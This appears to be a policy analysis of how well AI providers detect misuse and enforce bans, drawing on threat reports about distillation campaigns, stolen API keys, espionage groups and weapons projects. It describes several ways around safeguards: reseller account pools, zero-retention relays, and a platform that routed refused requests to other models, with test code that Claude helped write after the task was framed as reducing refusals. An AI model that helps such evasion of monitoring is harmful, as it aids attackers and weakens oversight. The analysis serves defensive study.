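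So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

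In the trial, people with access to AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions, which comes to roughly 850 prompts each. That fits Greenblatt and Shlegeris's guess of hundreds or thousands of queries, at least for beginners. If a company detected 5% of harmful queries, it would almost certainly catch someone who sent 850 of them.

Yet most of those prompts would probably have looked harmless to a monitor. People learning to keep cells alive ask much the same questions whatever their purpose. The n in the formula counts only the queries in which a monitor could realistically recognise misuse. If ten of the 850 prompts revealed what the person was making, the company would have a 40% chance of catching him.

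The figure of 850 also doesn't show how many prompts a successful attacker needs. Most participants failed, and those who used the models more intensively were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Someone who already has laboratory skills might need help with just one difficult step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, counting queries works worst against the people best able to use a few good answers.

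Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025. Newer models are much more capable, but the newer evidence comes mostly from tasks done on computers. The same review cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of digital biology tasks than novices with only the internet. That study doesn't cover the latest models either, because its 57 novices used 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials.

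AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, may reduce the number of prompts more sharply. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that combine biology with software, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly assembled DNA. One instruction to an agent like this could replace a long exchange of questions and answers, though someone would still have to obtain the materials and run the laboratory.

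The company may still get many chances to notice the misuse, because a monitor can examine each of the agent's actions as well as the user's prompt. For detection, one instruction followed by a hundred recognisably harmful actions is closer to a hundred queries than to one. But an agent can take those actions very quickly, so it may finish before anyone reviews them.

The newest comparison of models is in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026. Reflection tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with an early version of its Beam model than with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. No published laboratory trial seems to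 have tested whether 2026 models help novices, so we can't tell from Hong and colleagues' result how many answers an attacker would need today.

### When the harm is faster than the review

Enforcement can also come too late when a harm finishes quickly, even if it takes hundreds of steps. Anthropic describes several intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one, the attackers used a single stolen developer token (a credential that gives software access to a system) to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, they used AI agents for nearly all of the work and took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours.

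Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions, evenly spaced over three hours, and monitors have a 5% chance of flagging each one. The monitors will almost certainly flag at least one action, and on average the first flag comes at about the twentieth, 36 minutes after the start. A reviewer who responds within an hour of that flag can stop the attack roughly halfway through. If nobody reviews the flag until the next morning, the attackers will already have taken control.

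Other cases lasted much longer. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. The report doesn't give the time Anthropic took to notice these attackers, so these figures don't measure its review time. But they show that misuse can continue for weeks, long enough for a three-hour intrusion to succeed many times.

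Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested that the company could limit the damage from slow reviews by pausing users who have many queries waiting for a human to read. But an attacker who needs only a few queries may never have many waiting. The company could instead pause anyone after a single flag, though this would also affect innocent customers. If the monitors flag 0.1% of harmless queries at random, about one legitimate user in ten would be paused within their first hundred queries. That might be acceptable on a special endpoint for biology if reviewers worked quickly, but it would be very disruptive on a general chatbot.

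An automated monitor can respond while an attack is under way. In Brown and colleagues' simulated campaigns, the monitor that combined evidence across accounts caught attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Early detection may be possible in hacking because, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, an agent often does something recognisably harmful, such as stealing passwords, several steps before it completes the attack. An earlier flag is useful only if the system can stop the agent immediately, so such monitoring is closer to blocking misuse than to punishing it.

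A biological attack could take months, because a person who gets a dangerous answer still has to acquire materials, learn techniques and repeat failed experiments. The police might therefore be able to stop him long after his last query, provided the company noticed one of his queries and knew who sent it. That is hard when the attack needs only a few answers. A cloud intrusion often involves more queries, which makes it easier to detect, but leaves less time to intervene. An intimate deepfake takes few queries and can be finished quickly, so the company has little to detect and little time to act.

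### Why threat reports can't reveal the detection rate

Checking these calculations against the companies' records would require knowing what share of attackers each company catches. Threat reports describe some of the attackers a company caught, but nobody knows how many it missed. A company that reports 100 disrupted operations could have missed five others or 10,000.

The published cases also aren't a fair sample of those Anthropic caught. The company says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This makes sense for a report meant to warn other companies, but readers can't use the mix of cases to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

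Detection also makes low-volume misuse look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 attackers each send 100 harmful queries, another 100 each send five, and each query has a 5% chance of being detected. The company would catch about 99 attackers from the first group and 23 from the second. More than 80% of the attackers it knows about would have sent 100 queries, compared with half of all attackers. Someone who studied only the detected cases might conclude that serious misuse usually takes many queries, and that monitoring therefore works well.

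Finding no cases of misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the models in its case studies. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, or a few attackers may have got past them unnoticed.

By reviewing old traffic, a company can find cases that its usual monitors missed, though someone still has to recognise them. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

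Tests with known attackers can measure a detection rate because the researchers know how many attempts there were. In the red-team exercise for Brown and colleagues' monitor, it caught one type of attack in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). The six testers were working on set hacking tasks, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the monitor would catch a stranger who wants the answer to one biology question.

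A company could also estimate how many attackers it misses by comparing two monitors. Suppose one finds 40 attackers, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second monitor found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the two work independently, the second probably found about 30% of all attackers, so the total is near 100. Together the monitors found 58, so they missed about 42. But if both tend to catch the same obvious attackers, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Attackers who make only a few requests, none of which either monitor would flag, would hardly affect the estimate.

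## Anonymous, stolen and resold accounts

Greenblatt and Shlegeris reached their 99.4% by assuming that each attacker keeps one identity, which their plan secured with a passport check. On an ordinary chatbot or API, a ban cancels a single credential, such as a login or an API key. The banned user keeps his plans and any answers he already has, and can continue as soon as he gets another credential.

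A ban also doesn't disable what the user has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, according to Anthropic, a consultant to Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned his account.

### Whom the provider sees

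If someone opens an account under a false identity, the provider's records describe a customer who doesn't exist. A ban makes the real user lose the account and whatever money he spent on it. If he paid with a stolen card, the money may be somebody else's.

When someone uses a stolen account or API key, the provider sees a real customer, often a company with a long record of harmless use. Anthropic says the thief can sell the access, use computing power that somebody else pays for, and hide his activity under the owner's name. The provider can cancel the key, but the owner's software then stops working until the owner replaces the key, and the thief may have many others.

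The owner's traffic also makes the thief harder to spot. If a company sends 10,000 queries a day and a thief adds 100 harmful ones, the harmful queries make up about 1% of the account's history. Similar dilution weakened the monitors in Brown and colleagues' benchmark.

A reseller network sells access to hosted models through many accounts that it controls. The provider sees the reseller's accounts, and banning one interrupts service for everyone using it, including customers who bought cheap access but did not misuse the model. The customer who did misuse it can continue through the reseller's other accounts.

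These categories overlap, since resellers often stock stolen keys. Some of their customers are also victims. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

The real user may not know which model he is using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, an engineer at a large state-owned company, sent requests containing internal code and working passwords. Anthropic's rules can't deter someone who thinks he is using Kimi, and a ban on the account that relayed his request would not apply to him.

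### What a ban costs when accounts are replaceable

Suppose again that the company has a 5% chance of detecting each harmful query, and that it bans the account as soon as it detects one. An account then lasts for 20 harmful queries on average. Someone who needs a hundred will lose about five accounts:

100 × 0.05 = 5

He would lose about five accounts on average to get a hundred answers, and between two and nine about 93% of the time. The monitors are no worse than before, but getting caught no longer stops him.

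More generally, if he needs n harmful queries, the detection rate is d and each replacement account costs him c, the bans cost him on average:

n × d × c

If replacing a banned account costs $20 and takes an hour's work, someone who has to do it five times to make a hundred harmful queries spends an extra $100 and five hours. That might deter a teenager who wants to make a cruel picture, but not a criminal who expects to extort a million dollars.

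Better monitors increase the number of accounts an attacker loses only in proportion to the detection rate. If the rate rises from 5% to 20%, the attacker loses 20 accounts instead of five. The company can also make each account more expensive to obtain, for instance by checking identities.

The company can do more by linking accounts. If one detection leads it to ten accounts that belong to the same person, and it closes them all, the number of accounts needed to make a hundred queries rises to about 50. Anthropic says it tries to do this with resellers by tracing suspicious accounts to an organisation and acting against them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

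Each new account is also another opportunity for the user to reveal his identity. If there is a 2% chance that he does so each time, the company has about a 10% chance of identifying him after five accounts and a 64% chance after fifty. Frequent bans could therefore help the police even if no single ban achieves much. This only works if somebody investigates the banned accounts and the user opens the replacements himself.

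A reseller does that work for him. It also spreads the loss over all its customers, who may notice only a brief interruption. If a network with 20,000 open accounts loses five, it has lost 0.025% of its stock.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest published test of account bans comes from distillation, training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude and doesn't sell Claude in China.

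In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. The developers bought access from resellers, and Anthropic says that whenever it banned one of the resellers' accounts, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

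Anthropic has since accused more companies and published figures for several campaigns. The last column below divides the exchanges by the accounts.

| Campaign, as Anthropic attributes it | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, up to February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |
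| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

At a detection rate of 5% per exchange, an account would have lasted about 20 exchanges. Even if Anthropic eventually banned every account in the table, it did so only once in every 56 to 2,800 exchanges, a detection rate of between 1.8% and 0.04%.

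These rates don't apply directly to someone who asks about weapons, because requests from a distillation campaign usually look like ordinary programming or data analysis, and a biology monitor should do better. But they do show how little bans can hinder someone whose requests each look harmless. At the average for the first row, someone who sent a hundred such requests would probably not lose an account.

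Anthropic says that the operators of the Alibaba campaign had two main pools of accounts. When it banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts had been carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies seem to have been buying from the same resellers.

The bans did not noticeably reduce the traffic. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story about a letter to US senators, reports 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million. If its first count was complete, about 122 million of these came after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. But the later total may include earlier traffic that Anthropic missed in its first count. Anthropic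 hasn't said when it banned the first pool, so we can't tell from the totals what the operators would have done without the ban.

### How far to trust these figures

The accused companies have said little in public. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax the day after Anthropic's February post. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours.

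The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. After US agencies made similar accusations in September, the Commerce Ministry called them groundless and called the campaign against distillation a pretext for monopoly, The Straits Times reports in *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated an earlier ministry statement about Moonshot, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In its introduction, CSET observes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

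*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He thinks Anthropic is trying to stop others from advancing the way it did. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too. These replies are mostly about whether distillation is legitimate, and they don't explain the thousands of accounts.

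Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since unauthorised distillation could help rivals undercut it as it prepares to go public, according to NDTV Profit. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers and close loopholes that let them use advanced US chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Fortune (2026) says that if Alibaba did copy Claude, this could be evidence of Claude's value.

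Others have made similar claims. OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on 8 September, according to MeriTalk. But OpenAI and the US government both have a stake in these claims, because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and the US government competes with China.

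Outsiders can't easily check which company was behind an account. Anthropic says it relied on technical records, and sometimes on confirmation from other firms. It is in a much better position to know how many accounts it banned and whether similar traffic resumed than who was behind them. Those details also matter most here, because a replacement account defeats a ban whether it belongs to Alibaba or to someone else.

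### A platform for virologists

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could affect how easily it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research may lead to better vaccines but may also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic therefore investigated further, although its classifier had apparently blocked every exchange related to the application.

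The investigation led to a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform disguised where their requests came from and used a service that kept no record of what they asked. The platform's developers knew that scientists disliked having requests blocked, so they built it to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse.

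Anthropic banned all the accounts it had associated with the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and the other affected AI companies what it had found.

The operator (Anthropic uses only this term, which could mean a group) regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The scientists also continued to reach Claude through other companies that offered it without keeping records.

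After the ban, the developer changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. He also wrote a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because he had described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also went ahead, and Claude helped edit the written results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts it connects to the group.

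The operator therefore lost a few days to the ban and had to buy some new subscriptions. Anthropic's classifier had more effect because it had blocked the original requests and made Claude unattractive for the most sensitive work. But this protected the public only to the extent that the next provider's safeguards also worked. A scientist whose request Claude refused could get an answer from a competitor's model on the same platform, and Anthropic would no longer see his requests.

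The case is weak evidence of an approaching biological attack, since Anthropic alleges no harmful intent and it's unclear how much the AI models helped the scientists. It is much stronger evidence that bans can fail, because the platform was running again within days even though Anthropic had correctly identified it, acted against all of it and involved the authorities.

### When the provider keeps no record

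The platform used a service with a zero data retention policy, under which the provider keeps no record of an exchange once the model has answered. Many customers have good reasons to want this. A hospital, for example, may not want another company to store its patients' details.

Under zero data retention, a provider can still monitor requests as they arrive and use a classifier to block them. But a reviewer who receives a flag the next morning can't read the surrounding conversation. If police bring a warrant, the provider may be able to tell them who paid for the account, but not what the user asked. A request to preserve evidence for 90 days can't recover conversations the provider didn't keep.

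The provider also loses the chance to recheck old exchanges with a better monitor. Suppose someone sends 20 harmful queries and the monitor has a 5% chance of detecting each one. If the misses are independent, the provider has a 64% chance of noticing him. A year later, it builds a monitor that detects 20% of such queries. Running the new monitor on the old exchanges would give it a 99% chance of finding him, but if it didn't keep them, the chance stays at 64%.

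Retaining exchanges also lets investigators examine an operation as a whole. A request to edit a paper may look harmless on its own, but less so beside a grant application that somebody submitted two months earlier. Anthropic could not have conducted its recent review of 30 days of activity by certain state institutions without stored exchanges.

In the virology case, the developers used some accounts outside the zero-retention service to build their platform, which probably explains how Anthropic could describe the code in such detail while saying much less about what the scientists had asked. A more careful developer might have left no such record. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that providers need to keep some data to offer these capabilities safely. That would reduce confidentiality for customers who want it for legitimate reasons, though a provider could limit the loss by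 keeping data only on sensitive subjects.

### Attackers who use someone else's key

A hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) used stolen API keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic says that he worked alone, in spring 2026, and switched between several keys, which hid his requests among those of the keys' real owners.

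Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. He took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some included people's political opinions. He then combined stolen data with data from earlier leaks and published a service where anyone could look up people connected to the movement he opposed. Even if Anthropic had banned him at that point, it couldn't have taken the service down or recovered the records.

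Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters also stole AI keys from several of their victims. One attacker used a single key for about three weeks, and broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity-verification company, and continued to attack a non-profit that the group had already breached.

This attacker seems to have needed only one key, and its owner paid for it. Five accounts per hundred queries would have been fairly expensive by comparison. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests he made or how the misuse was discovered, so we can't calculate a detection rate. But the cost of replacing accounts matters only if the provider's monitors work well, because a user who isn't banned doesn't need a new account.

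The provider can also raise the price of a stolen key only so far. Stricter registration checks don't stop a thief from using a key whose owner has already passed them. The owner may be better able to stop the thief, by storing keys more carefully, setting a spending limit and looking into unexpected bills. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over keys for several providers, then used them to continue his attacks on that company and others. To each provider, this would have looked like a legitimate AI company using its models for technical work.

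### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

People who use stolen keys are sometimes identified. Security Affairs reports that in July 2024, Microsoft discovered someone was using API keys stolen from its paying customers to generate prohibited content with Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. That December, Microsoft sued the people responsible in a federal court in Virginia without knowing their names, according to Tech Monitor.

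Two months later, Microsoft announced in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it had identified four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls their network Storm-2139 and says its members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits* adds that Microsoft also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names.

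According to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin, Microsoft alleges that the defendants got around the service's safeguards and produced sexually explicit material, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. These are allegations in a civil case, and Microsoft has an interest in showing that it protects its customers.

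Microsoft said it wanted to stop the defendants, dismantle their operation and deter others. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, its later list of actions against cybercrime, includes the case under another name, FizzDogg, and refers to the operation in the past tense. There seems to be no public record of a judgment against the four or of a criminal conviction, so it is hard to know whether the lawsuit punished anyone. Losing their anonymity may have been a penalty, though.

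The case shows that a company can sometimes trace a stolen key to a named person. This took Microsoft about seven months, and it pursued the people it considered the main developers of the tools, not everyone who had made pictures with them. That is a sensible use of limited resources, because one developer may supply many users. But it did not protect the people in the pictures, since the pictures already existed. It also seems unlikely that a company could devote seven months and a federal lawsuit to each of the thousands of accounts in a reseller's network.

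### Do bans still cost enough?

A defender of bans could reply that they don't have to be final to be useful. If replacing accounts takes time and money, and the user ends up with a worse model, many people will give up and the rest will do less harm. This is reasonable, and bans may well stop people who have no contacts among resellers and little interest in finding any. Threat reports wouldn't show how many such people there are, because someone who gives up after one ban isn't a notable case.

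The published cases suggest that the delay is short. The virology platform was back within days, and the Alibaba-linked operators already had a second pool of accounts. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal if an attacker loses access to his victim in the middle of a three-hour intrusion, but it matters much less in a research project that lasts months.

The cost in money is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't publish what its banned users paid. US agencies say that Chinese AI companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story. The hacktivist and the extortionists left the owners of the keys to pay for their use. Anthropic says SenseTime bought some of its training data from vendors who had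 recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. Banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have cut off that supply.

Bans alone don't seem to have cut off access to the best models. A fraudulent account generally gives access to the same models as a legitimate one. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

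Safeguards on the models themselves had a clearer effect. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable but gave up after the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, which they considered less well guarded. Separately, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on bird flu. Because classifiers on stronger models blocked such requests, he could only use two of Anthropic's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that their help was limited and mostly clerical.

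In both cases, the user could get an account but couldn't get the best model to give him the answers he wanted. Opening a new account doesn't remove that obstacle, but the obstacle depends on safeguards that withstand jailbreaks.

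## State-affiliated users beyond legal reach

Microsoft took about seven months to identify four people who had used stolen keys. A user who works for a government can be much easier to identify and still be beyond legal reach. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, and the people behind three Iranian accounts hid their location when they registered. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which state propaganda institution they worked for and what they did there. Anthropic checked this against public sources and banned the accounts. It could do little more, because the users were planning propaganda for state institutions that exist to produce it.

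When a suspect lives abroad, police normally ask his country to extradite him, which means handing him over for trial. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese ones. Either country could prosecute the suspect itself, but it has no reason to if it asked him to do the work. A ban also has little effect on someone who works for a state, because he keeps his salary, his colleagues have his files, and somebody else can register the next account.

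Not everyone whose work serves a state is this well protected. A small Russian team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Its members claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this and concluded that they were probably freelancers. They had nine accounts and used eight only for ordinary freelance work. Losing those eight may have hurt them more than losing the ninth. An intelligence officer, who has no civilian clients, would not face that loss.

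### Three espionage groups

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers GTG-1002, a group that the company describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.) The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

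Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Some passwords that Claude reported finding didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The company doesn't give its evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them, notifying victims and working with the authorities. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a network, and two to six hours to extract a database. A full intrusion might take three to ten hours, so ten days would be enough for 24 to 80 of them in a row. The group won't have managed that many, because it was losing accounts throughout, but it had time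 to finish some of the intrusions it had started.

The bans stopped the group from using Claude to hack, but could not remove it from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may never have had a Claude account. Only the victims could remove the intruders from their networks, so Anthropic's warning probably mattered more to them than its bans.

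The second group, GTG-20006, spied mainly on Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments place in the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. As evidence, Anthropic cites the group's choice of targets, its methods and a Russian-speaking operator. Microsoft had also published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's techniques, which involved hotel Wi-Fi.

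GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Claude helped at every stage, but perhaps its most valuable job was maintaining the group's malicious software. Security companies normally slow hackers down by learning to recognise such software, which forces the hackers to rewrite it. This group had AI agents check whether security products could recognise its software and, if so, rebuild it automatically.

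Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, but doesn't say how long the group went without a model or whether the group came back. A ban would have stopped the automatic rebuilding until the group found another model or did the work by hand. The software it had already built would have kept working until somebody detected it, and nobody could recover the stolen mailboxes.

The link to a state is weaker in the third case. Anthropic traced GTG-10007 to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for an offensive hacking job. The group targeted about fifty organisations and collected foreign military documents of the kind Chinese intelligence would want, but Anthropic doesn't name an agency that employed it.

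These students used Claude to search security products for flaws that the makers didn't know about. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and some of their systems kept running while they were away. A ban immediately stops any unattended work that depends on Claude, but it doesn't affect the working attacks the group had already saved. Those become useless only when the makers fix the flaws, so telling the makers would do more good than closing the accounts. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with partners "where appropriate" in its cyber cases, but doesn't specify what it shared in this one.

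The Chinese authorities might have had their own reason to act against this group. Anthropic says the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims in China, although it also scanned foreign governments. Chinese police could arrest the students for attacking Chinese companies if they were working on their own initiative, but an arrest would be much less likely if a state agency had hired them. Anthropic could not establish from their accounts which was the case.

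### Weapons programmes that had already taken what they needed

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic doesn't say whom they worked for. The Houthi movement has long controlled most of northern Yemen, so a foreign court would have trouble finding anyone there to carry out an arrest.

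Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software.

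The ban therefore cut the cell off from Claude, which had done its engineering, but the cell kept the work Claude had already produced. Losing Claude may still be a serious setback. A simulation can help test a design, but it won't necessarily explain why a real rocket failed, and when the cell's rocket failed, its members first went back to Claude. Nobody outside the cell seems to know how much the ban delayed the programme, which depends on whether its members understood the code well enough to continue alone or could get another model to do it for them.

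Anthropic says that in its weapons development cases it banned every account it could link to the users, "which shut down the whole operation". This can only mean the operation on Claude. In both the Yemeni case and that of a Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, Anthropic had evidence that some of the work could continue elsewhere.

One user's software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and ranked which targets to suppress first. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through the project, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic used account records and material flagged by its safeguards to link him to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

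The researcher had also connected the software to a model he ran on his own internal network. When Anthropic banned his accounts, he lost Claude's help with a thirteenth version, but he presumably kept the twelfth and his own model, which no foreign company could switch off. He had used Claude despite having that model, which suggests that Claude was better at some of the work. If so, the ban left him with a weaker assistant.

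Written work is equally hard to take back after a ban. Another user in China had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. Anthropic thinks he was associated with a defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the Chinese navy. Banning him may have kept him from producing another draft with Claude, but the manufacturer could still submit the one it had.

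### Front organisations and fake journalists

Influence operations, unlike weapons programmes, depend on people not knowing who is behind them. A provider that exposes such an operation may do it lasting damage even if the operators get new accounts the next day.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers two operations that OpenAI reported on 8 October 2026. In the first, users in Russia ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and interfere in several countries' domestic politics. It employed local people to interview experts and write reports, and OpenAI thinks they did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

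The operators used ChatGPT for public material and internal reports on their success. OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-level scale of impact, higher than any other it had disrupted, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. But some of the internal reports were unreliable, because the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved.

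In the second operation, users in Iran invented seven journalists and had ChatGPT polish their articles and write emails pitching them to editors. CNA reports that about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a hired company. It traced each operation to a country but did not identify who was ultimately running either one.

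The bans stopped these users from writing with the accounts OpenAI had found, but didn't close the Social Research Center's website or remove the articles. Publicity could do more, because people who were unknowingly helping can now stop. A Bolivian researcher can resign, and an editor can take an article down and check the next freelancer more carefully. Nobody has yet published evidence that this happened, but publicity is a realistic way to stop an operation without arresting anyone in Moscow or Tehran.

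Bans work less well when propagandists already own the outlet. Anthropic banned a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, Russia's Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The user lost a fast way to write and edit, but the station still had its transmitter, staff and listeners.

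Exposure also matters less for an operation that few people have noticed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that tried to turn Americans against new data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that the effort had spread meaningfully beyond the network's own activity. Banning the accounts may have been easy and worthwhile, but it probably prevented little influence.

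### Who comes back after a ban

Providers have published some evidence that political operators return. Nimmo reports that a probable Russian influence operation came back to ChatGPT after OpenAI acted against it, and used the model to write prompts for other companies' video generators. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned another group of Russian accounts, which were promoting a supposed community of experts in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that the people behind these accounts had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's restrictions on Russia. They may have had no connection to the earlier operation, but they were evidently able to get accounts.

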